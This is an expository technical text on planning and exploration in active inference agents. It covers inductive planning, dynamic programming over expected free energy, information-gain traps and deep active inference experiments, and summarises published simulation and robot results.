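Two agents that already knew the rules and looked only one move ahead tried the same 100 problems, with 12 moves allowed per problem. One had preferences over what it saw and solved only the problems that needed four moves or fewer. The other had the target as its intended state and solved all 100, including problems that needed eight moves or more.

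The first agent failed because an arrangement can look almost right and still be many moves from the target. Suppose the target is a single stack of red, green, blue and yellow, from bottom to top, and the agent has the same stack with red and green swapped. Ten of the 12 positions on the towers match, but the bottom ball has to come out, so all four balls must leave the tower and return, which takes eight moves. The first move removes the yellow ball and reduces the number of matching positions to eight. A planner that looks one move ahead and compares appearances therefore scores this move as a step away from the target.

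The test shows how much the distances help, but not that the search has to run backwards. With only 360 arrangements, a forward search that recorded the arrangements it had visited would also have found every solution. Friston and colleagues compared an agent that could see one move ahead with an agent whose marks could extend 64 moves back from the goal, but did not test a forward planner of similar depth.

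In the maze test, the agent could see only whether its current square was white or black, and it preferred white squares. After 256 steps of exploration, it received a distant target as its intended state. When it preferred white to black by a log odds of 1, or about 2.7 to 1, it took a short cut across one black square. At a log odds of 4, or about 55 to 1, it took a path of about 20 steps that avoided all the black squares.

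Strong preferences remove moves onto undesirable squares from the program's map before the marking starts, while weak ones leave those moves in place. The agent therefore did not weigh the extra steps of a detour against how undesirable a black square was, and a designer can't use this method to ask for a detour of up to ten steps but no longer. If black squares surrounded the target, strong preferences would leave no path to it, so the marks would never reach the agent and it would have no guidance from the method.

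Friston and colleagues also simulated the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to return a bouncing ball. An agent without intended states learned to avoid misses because each miss brought unpredictable input. On a wide, shallow court it managed at most four hits in a row, since it didn't look far enough ahead to move the paddle in time. An agent whose intended state was hitting the ball played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time.

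### Dynamic programming for expected free energy

Inductive planning records only whether a path exists. Dynamic programming also works backwards, but it scores every action in every state, so it can account for penalties and probabilities along the way. Paul and colleagues applied it to expected free energy in 2023.

1. For the last step of the plan, calculate the risk of each action in each state.
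2. Turn these scores into action probabilities with a softmax.
3. Go back one step. Score each action by its own risk plus the average score of what would follow, using the table from the later step.
4. Repeat until the table reaches the present.

For a state s and an action a at time t, the score is

$$G_t(a|s) = D_{KL}[Q(o_{t+1}|s,a)\,\|\,C] + E_{s',a'}\big[G_{t+1}(a'|s')\big]$$

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Sophisticated inference uses almost the same recursion, but its forward search may score the same state many times because many branches can lead to it. Dynamic programming scores each state once per time step. Paul and colleagues leave out the ambiguity term for simplicity, but note that it can be added back.

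In the graph with the dead end, going through A costs 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, while moving to D costs 1 at every step. Assuming the agent acts well at later steps, dynamic programming chooses A at a horizon of six or more and D at a horizon of four or fewer. Dynamic programming doesn't remove the critical horizon, but it makes planning over a long horizon computationally feasible.

With 100 states, four actions and 30 steps, the table has 12,000 entries, while there are about 10^18 fixed policies of that length. Paul and colleagues say the computation grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps, but this counts only the entries. If every action could lead to any of the 100 states, each entry would need an average over 100 outcomes. That would take about 1.2 million operations in total, which is still very little for a computer.

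They tested the method on the same grids as their one-step planner. The agent learned its tables from experience and set its preferences to the goal only after reaching it for the first time. It matched Dyna-Q when the goal stayed in place and did better when the goal moved every ten episodes. The agent could keep its map when the goal moved, so it only needed new preferences.

In the first episodes, the agent took longer to reach the goal than an agent moving at random. Paul and colleagues attribute this to exploration, although their planning formula contains only risk. Part of the reason may be that vague predictions have low risk, which affected the agents of Torresan and colleagues.

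### When the outcome of a move is uncertain

Inductive planning can go wrong when moves depend on chance. In the graph with the dead end, suppose that an agent moving from S to D has a 5% chance of reaching the goal instead. If ε is 0.01, this counts as a possible move, so S is marked in round 1 and only the goal is an acceptable next state. Moving to A then scores 23 and staying scores 22. Moving to D scores 0.95 × 21, or about 20, because it avoids the penalty one time in 20. The agent favours D because it has the lowest score, even though that move traps it 95% of the time.

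A threshold above 0.05 would restore the safe route. But a high threshold also deletes real routes where moves often fail, such as those across a slippery floor. Dynamic programming handles this case better because it uses the probabilities themselves. Over six steps, moving to D has an average cost of 5.7, compared with 5 for the safe route.

Nuijten and de Vries warn of a similar optimism in planners that infer future states and actions together. If the planner can adjust its beliefs about how the world responds, it shifts probability towards the states it prefers and favours plans that depend on luck. Nuijten and de Vries prevent this by holding those beliefs fixed during planning. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* reports that agents minimising expected free energy avoided risky paths in a noisy grid.

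Uncertainty about the present state causes a different problem. Planning with a table that has one entry per state assumes that the agent will know its state at every later step, so finding out has no value. In the T-shaped maze, visiting the cue has a cost of 1 and the reward has a cost of −2. An agent that plans two moves ahead with such a table calculates a total cost of 1 − 2 = −1 for visiting the cue and then collecting the reward. It calculates 0 − 2 = −2 for waiting and then collecting the reward, because it assumes that it will know the right arm by then. If the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, choosing one at random has an average cost of 0. So the agent waits, and it does the same every time it replans.

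*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* reports behaviour that fits this explanation. In the Reactivity Maze, a cue shows which of two places is the goal. One planner allowed for the randomness of the moves but had no reward for information. It never visited the cue, reached the right goal in 44% of 100 episodes, and earned an average of −0.12, less than the 0.33 it would have earned in the safe place. Its plans let later actions depend on which place was the goal, so it probably planned as if it would know by then. When the rewards for information were added, the planner visited the cue every time and reached the right goal in 98% of episodes.

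A table of beliefs instead of states would avoid the problem in principle, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

### Which traps this removes

Friston and colleagues say inductive planning is suitable only when the agent has precise goals and precise knowledge of how states lead to one another. The agent must also know roughly which state it is in, and the states must be few enough to list. The four balls on three towers have 360 arrangements, but ten balls would have about 240 million.

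When moves are deterministic and these conditions hold, inductive planning removes local minima. Every marked state except the goal has a neighbour that was marked one round earlier, so each move brings the agent one step closer to the goal. In such cases the method solves a real planning problem. The agent in the walled grid always knew the map and its own position, but it got stuck because its distance measure was misleading and its horizon was short.

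Other traps come from missing knowledge, and the criticism is fair for these. Suppose the agent in the walled grid has never tried moving from (0,1) to (0,2), so its map doesn't contain that move. The marks spread back from the exit through (2,1), (2,2) and (1,2) to (0,2), and stop there. The start never gets a mark, so the agent falls back on its prior preferences. If these are based on Manhattan distance and the agent plans one step ahead, it stays at the start unless something else makes it explore.

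Dynamic programming removes fewer traps because it keeps the designer's preferences. It can remove traps caused by too short a planning horizon, but if those preferences make staying the best plan for the whole episode, the agent will stay.

### Learned maps in 2025 and 2026

Two later studies applied the idea to maps that the agent had learned. *From pixels to planning* (2025) built a model of Pong from 21,280 frames of random play. It kept 1,024 frames, from sequences that ran from one hit to the next without a miss, and compressed them into 233 events of four time steps each. Working backwards from the events that contained a hit, the method found a path to a hit within six events from all but the last few events. The agent then played 512 frames without a miss, even with randomness added to its actions.

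Backward planning added little here, because the selection of frames had already removed the dead ends. The paper acknowledges that the model could generate only expert play, and uses the backward step to choose the shortest of several good paths. In a version of Breakout where the paddle sometimes failed to move as predicted, the agent did miss the ball, and then had to wait until the game returned to a situation in its model.

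Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, tested an agent in a maze with 105 locations and tiles of only six colours. The agent learned the map in advance, then had to visit four reward locations in a repeating order. These locations changed in each of 40 blocks of 10,000 steps. A higher level of the agent chose the next goal, and the lower level penalised each location in proportion to its distance from that goal.

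After learning the repeating order in one block, the agent came close to the best possible reward in the other 39. An agent that trained on every block without learning the order failed to settle on a solution in three of them. All the agents navigated with the same lower level, so these results are evidence that learning the order helps, not that planning backwards does.

The method of Van de Maele and colleagues relaxes one of the conditions, because the agent doesn't need to know exactly where the goal is. The agent picks a likely location and goes there. If it finds no reward, it lowers its confidence in that location and picks again, so a wrong guess doesn't trap it for long. However, it picks a new goal only when it reaches the current one or finds a reward. If a door in the maze closed between the agent and its goal, the agent might wait indefinitely.

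## Exploration as a way out of a trap and as a source of new ones

An agent can't plan a route that uses a move missing from its map, whichever direction it searches. It has to try the move first. In active inference, information gain encourages this by lowering the expected free energy of plans from which the agent would learn something, which makes it favor those plans. But information gain frees the agent from a local minimum only if the agent would learn more by leaving than by staying, and by enough to outweigh the worse states on the way.

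### When information gives no push

In a fully known maze such as the walled grid, the agent always sees its own cell and knows where every move leads. Every policy therefore has zero information gain, and adding this term to the score changes nothing.

Continuous movement can have the same problem. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* summarises a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries about agents in a linear world with Gaussian noise, whose actions simply push the state along. In one dimension, the information gain of the next observation is

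$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\Sigma}{R}\right)$$

Here Σ is the variance of the predicted position and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. The position itself doesn't appear in the formula, so if the noise is the same everywhere, every action has the same gain.

The information gain differs between actions again if the sensor works better in some places than in others. In the paper's example, the noise at position x is R = 1 + x² and the predicted variance is 2. Staying at position 0 brings 0.55 nats and moving to position 2 brings only 0.17, so the information gain favours staying. The gain also never falls to zero, because the position drifts at random and the agent has to keep measuring it. In the long run, the agent would gain about 0.48 nats per step at position 0 and 0.22 at position 2. If the sensor works best in a dead end, the information gain makes the trap deeper.

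### How much information it takes to leave

Suppose each unvisited cell in the walled grid has a floor colour that the agent can learn only by going there. The preferences use Manhattan distance at a precision of 1, and the agent plans one step ahead. At the start, moving up scores 1 nat worse than staying on preferences alone, so the agent moves up only if it expects to gain more than 1 nat of information from seeing the colour of (0,1). Three equally likely colours are enough, since they provide ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.

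At (0,1), however, the penalty for going on is 2 higher than for going back. With three colours, seeing a new cell isn't worth enough to offset this, so the agent returns to the start. It stays there for good because it has already seen the only cell within reach. With eight equally likely colours, each new cell is worth 2.08 nats, and the agent goes all the way to the exit.

A longer planning horizon reduces the amount of information needed.

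| Planning horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new cell must be worth more than (nats) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 |

Observing a colour with two equally likely values provides 0.69 nats of information. This is enough to free an agent with a horizon of five, two steps short of the critical horizon. The amounts in the table rise in proportion to the precision of the preferences, so the number of colours needed rises exponentially. At a precision of 3, the one-step planner would need at least 404 equally likely colours.

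Information gain also counts knowledge that the agent can no longer use. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) uses a T-shaped maze with cheese in one side arm and a shock in the other, where the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. The paper argues that even an agent planning one step ahead should visit the cue first, because the cue provides one bit (0.69 nats) of information about where the cheese is. But if the arms always show the cheese or the shock clearly, entering either arm provides the same information. The cue then scores better only if the agent prefers seeing it to an even chance of cheese or shock. A designer therefore can't rely on information gain alone to keep a short-sighted agent from an irreversible mistake.

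### Exploring a maze without a goal

Friston and colleagues tested exploration in the eight-by-eight maze from their 2020 work on sophisticated inference. This time the simulated rat didn't know which cells gave a shock and had no preferred location. Its score included a novelty term for what it would learn about each cell. It visited nearly every cell in 64 moves, because a cell lost its novelty once visited. When the researchers removed the terms that reward information, the rat went back to its first cell after one move and stayed there. The rat had no goal to reach, so this shows only that the novelty term caused the exploration.

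The size of that term matters for judging the result. The rat counted safe and painful outcomes in each cell, starting from 1/64 for each. With two possible outcomes, the average value of the published novelty formula simplifies to

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

where N is the total count for the cell. An unvisited cell has a count of 1/32 and a novelty of 16 nats, which falls to 0.48 after one visit. But an observation with two possible outcomes can't provide more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the exact information gain here is 0.67. The formula is a good approximation for large counts and a very poor one for counts this small.

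The difference could change what the rat does. At the earlier costs of −1 for a safe cell and 1 for a shock, an unknown cell has an average cost of 0. If the rat kept these preferences in the exploration run, the exact gain would bring the score of an unknown cell to −0.67. That is still worse than the −1 of a safe cell, so the rat would probably have stayed where it was. Its thorough exploration may therefore be due more to the approximation than to information gain as the theory defines it.

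Friston and colleagues then restored the preference for the centre and gave the rat five attempts of eight moves each, with a planning horizon of four. Within four attempts, it learned enough about the shocks to plan the shortest path. It explored only the region around that path, so it learned less about the rest of the maze than the rat without a goal. Because a horizon of four was also enough to get past the barrier when the rat knew the maze from the start, the experiment shows that novelty can lead an agent to learn an unfamiliar maze, but not that it can replace a longer horizon.

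### Models that never get corrected

An agent can also get stuck because its model is wrong and its own choices keep it from finding out. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, call this a "bad bootstrap". The agent starts with little data and forms a poor model. It then uses that model to choose poor actions, and the data from those actions support the same model.

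One demonstration of the problem used a simulated bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step it senses whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can then run forwards or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. A good strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble otherwise, but the bacterium has to learn what the two actions do.

Suppose the bacterium is facing up the gradient and believes that it will still face that way with probability 0.3 if it runs and 0.6 if it tumbles. It therefore tumbles, and experience lowers its estimate for tumbling to about 0.5, the true value. Because this is still above 0.3, the bacterium never runs and never discovers that running almost always keeps it facing up the gradient. If it had overestimated running instead, it would have tried running and corrected the error. The lasting errors in an agent that only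 pursues its goal are therefore pessimistic.

Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: by preferences alone, by information gain alone, by both together as in expected free energy, and at random. They trained 300 models for each combination of method and training length. To test the models, they placed each bacterium 400 units from the source and let it move for 1,000 steps without further learning. Every bacterium used expected free energy during the test, so only the learned models differed.

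The models learned by pursuing preferences alone barely improved, however long the training lasted. The other three kinds improved, and those trained with expected free energy needed the fewest steps. These were less accurate overall than the models trained on information gain alone or at random, because their training had concentrated on running up the gradient, which was the part of the model that mattered for this task.

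Agents that acted at random also avoided the trap, so the experiment shows that some exploration is necessary, but not that agents have to seek information. With only two actions and two sensor readings, random choices soon cover all the possibilities. In a larger problem, Tschantz and colleagues found that seeking information produced considerably more accurate models than acting at random.

Information gain may also be too weak to correct a confident error. Suppose the bacterium prefers facing up the gradient by a log odds of 1, so tumbling has an advantage of 0.2 nats over running. If its belief about running rests on a total count of 1, the expected information gain from one trial run is about 0.28 nats, so it runs. If the count is 10, the gain is only 0.05 nats, so it keeps tumbling. The value of a trial depends on how much evidence the agent thinks it has, even if that evidence is misleading.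 This value also doesn't grow while the agent neglects the action, unlike the bonus for neglected branches in a tree search.

### Planning for what the agent will learn

Sophisticated inference considers how later observations would change the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) extended this to beliefs about the model itself. In each simulated branch, its agent also updates the counts it learns from. It then uses each simulated observation to revise its beliefs about earlier steps, so it can plan to collect evidence that will explain something it has already seen.

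The test environment is a ten-by-ten grid where an agent needs food, water and sleep. A trial ends after 100 steps, or earlier if the agent goes too long without any one of them, with limits between 20 and 25 steps. The locations of all three depend on the season, which the agent can see only from a hill in the centre. Each season has a 95% chance of continuing at every step. The agent knows this, but has to learn where to find each resource in each season.

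When the new agent found a resource without knowing the season, it often went to the hill. Once it knew the current season, it could work out which season it had probably found the resource in, and so when to return to it. The other agents didn't show this behaviour.

Hodson and colleagues compared it with sophisticated inference and with Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also simulates its own learning while planning but values information only for the reward it could lead to. They tested the Bayes-adaptive method with and without a bonus for rarely visited states. All the agents planned nine steps ahead, in up to 2,000 series of trials. The table gives estimates from a statistical model.

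| Agent | Extra steps survived per trial of practice, trials 1–20 | Steps survived at trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 0.27 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.11 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive | 0.11 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive with bonus | 0.05 | 27.6 |

At trial 40, the new agent survived 8% longer than sophisticated inference and 35% longer than the Bayes-adaptive agent without the bonus. The two active inference agents eventually reached about the same level, but the new one did so 40% faster. Hodson and colleagues designed the grid to bring out the expected advantages of their method, so the lead may be smaller in other environments. They also added the simulated learning and the revision of earlier beliefs together, so the contribution of each is unclear.

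Exploration was a disadvantage when there was nothing to learn. When agents were given the seasons' layouts in advance, those using Bayesian reinforcement learning survived longer than those using sophisticated inference, probably because the latter made unnecessary trips to the hill.

The new agent still fell into learning traps. Early on, it sometimes linked a resource to the wrong season and built up counts for that mistaken link. It then kept visiting places where the resource was absent, and often died before it could collect better evidence. In one season, its beliefs about where to sleep became less accurate over time. Hodson and colleagues attribute this to incorrect learning rather than to a planning horizon that was too short. Planning to learn didn't prevent it, because the agent simulated its future learning with the same faulty model. Hodson and colleagues suggest that an agent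 could reset its beliefs when its predictions keep failing.

### A deep agent that settled on one action

Agents that see images need neural networks in place of tables, and these networks can change what the information gain term measures. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, an early version of which appeared in 2023, Champion, Grześ and colleagues took such an agent apart to find out why it failed. Its task was to move squares to the bottom left corner and hearts and ellipses to the bottom right. A shape that doesn't cross the bottom edge within 50 moves earns a reward of −1.

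The agent was built one network at a time. An encoder turned each image into a belief about the hidden state, a transition network predicted the next state, and a critic scored the actions. Over 500,000 training steps, a version that only maximised reward solved the task, whether it always took the best-scoring action or sometimes acted at random. The version that minimised expected free energy almost always moved down, and it failed under every action-selection rule tested.

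The reason lies in the score used to train the critic:

$$G \approx D_{KL}[P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\|\,Q(s_{t+1})] - \psi\, r_{t+1}$$

P is the transition network's prediction, Q is the encoder's belief after seeing the next image, r is the reward and ψ is the precision of the preferences. The first term is supposed to represent information gain, but it has a plus sign, so the agent lowers its score by choosing actions whose results it already predicts well. The agent always moved down, so it became very good at predicting the result. Down was also the best action to repeat endlessly, with an average reward of zero because half the shapes ended up on the wrong side.

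Suppose the agent predicts that two states are equally likely, and the next image will tell it which one is true with 90% reliability. The true information gain is 0.37 nats, which expected free energy subtracts. The approximation uses the belief after one particular image instead of averaging over possible images, and it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. This gives 0.51 nats, which the agent adds instead of subtracting, so it penalizes the action that would teach it something. The term that should prevent a bad bootstrap therefore causes one, because the agent avoids unfamiliar actions and never learns to predict them.

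Champion and colleagues tested the explanation by training agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then adding a fraction of the term. Even 1% of it sharply reduced the reward they collected. They also tested stronger preferences by raising ψ. With a larger critic network and ψ at 1, the agent that minimised expected free energy scored 0.09, while the one that maximised reward scored 1.0. With ψ at 1,000, the scores were 0.94 and 1.0, because the stronger preferences outweighed the harmful term but did not correct it.

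These results count against a formula that many deep agents have used, but not against information gain in general. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formula for deep active inference is still an open question, and note that an earlier deep agent, by Fountas and colleagues, solved the same task.

### Information gain in continuous spaces

In 2025, two groups reported deep agents whose information term did produce exploration. In *Active Inference with Dynamic Planning and Information Gain in Continuous Space*, Matsumoto, Fujii and colleagues simulated an agent moving freely through a T-shaped maze, where a coloured patch of floor showed which arm held the goal. Their network reduces the divergence between its beliefs before and after an observation when explaining past observations, and increases it when planning. During planning, the divergence term therefore has the sign that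 Champion and colleagues' agent lacked.

| Agent | Trials in which it checked the patch | Trials in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With information gain | 96% | 94% |
| Earlier version, goal only | 0% | 60% |
| Habits only | 55% | 70% |

Each agent had 100 trials. The agent that considered only the goal always went straight to an arm, so its 60% was due to chance. All three agents learned from recordings in which half the routes included the coloured patch, so they had to choose the informative route but did not have to discover it.

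Matsumoto and colleagues also had to stop the agent from exploring too long. With a fixed balance between the exploration and goal terms, the expected free energy rose again as the agent approached the goal, which could have led it to explore instead. They therefore gave the goal more weight as the agent's predictions became more certain.

*Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) compared navigation with and without information gain on a real robot. In a situation that required exploration, the robot with only a goal term largely stayed in place. With information gain, it turned to collect new views and worked out where it was. The information-gain term averaged 13.3 in uncertain situations and 0.09 in the others, so it seems to have responded to uncertainty rather than to any new image.

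### When a route becomes blocked

Matsumoto and colleagues added an obstacle to their maze, at a random place along the top corridor where the agent couldn't see it from the start. The agent planned a direct path, detected the obstacle on the way and changed course. It reached the goal in 97% of trials when it could use the last 60 time steps to work out its situation. With 30 steps, success fell to 74%, and with one step to 36%. The agent still checked the coloured patch at least as often, but could no longer use the information it collected. Half the recordings it had learned from included an obstacle, so the detour was familiar.

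A complete closure requires the agent to change its map. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2024) describes an agent that adds an imagined room to its map behind every door it sees, so an unopened door remains a source of information that it can plan to return to. In a nine-room maze, the agent learned all the connections in an average of 14.4 steps, where visiting every room takes at least 11. With 16 rooms, it needed 34 steps, compared with a minimum of 15. A rival method that didn't aim for unexplored rooms needed more than 200 steps in the smaller maze.

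They then tested ten agents in a copy of a maze that the psychologist Edward Tolman used with rats. Three routes of increasing length led to the goal, and the agents could plan up to 14 steps ahead, enough to foresee reaching the goal by any route. Each agent had 12 runs with all the routes open, 12 with an obstacle at point A, which closed the shortest route, and 12 with an obstacle at point B, which closed both the shortest and the middle routes.

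| Obstacle | Shortest route | Middle route | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 27 | 28 |
| At A | 0 | 70 | 49 |
| At B | 0 | 36 | 48 |

The agents changed routes each time, although they could detect an obstacle only by touching it. After a failed move, they reduced the count for the old connection as well as adding to the count for the new result. Otherwise, an agent would need about as many failures as it has had successes to learn that a path has closed.

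The agents also kept exploring when it no longer helped. With every route open, they took the shortest one in fewer than half of the counted attempts, because the longer routes still offered information. The 36 attempts on the middle route in the last row seem to include trips to a route that was already closed, since de Tinguy and colleagues report that the agents occasionally went back to check it. The researchers had weighted the goal twice as heavily as information, and a higher weight on the goal would presumably have reduced these detours.

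Some rechecking is useful if obstacles can disappear. In this agent, connections that it hasn't used for a long time gradually weaken, which makes them uncertain and worth another visit. An agent that never forgets would have little reason to go back, because a well-tested move has almost no novelty, so it could keep avoiding a door long after someone had opened it.
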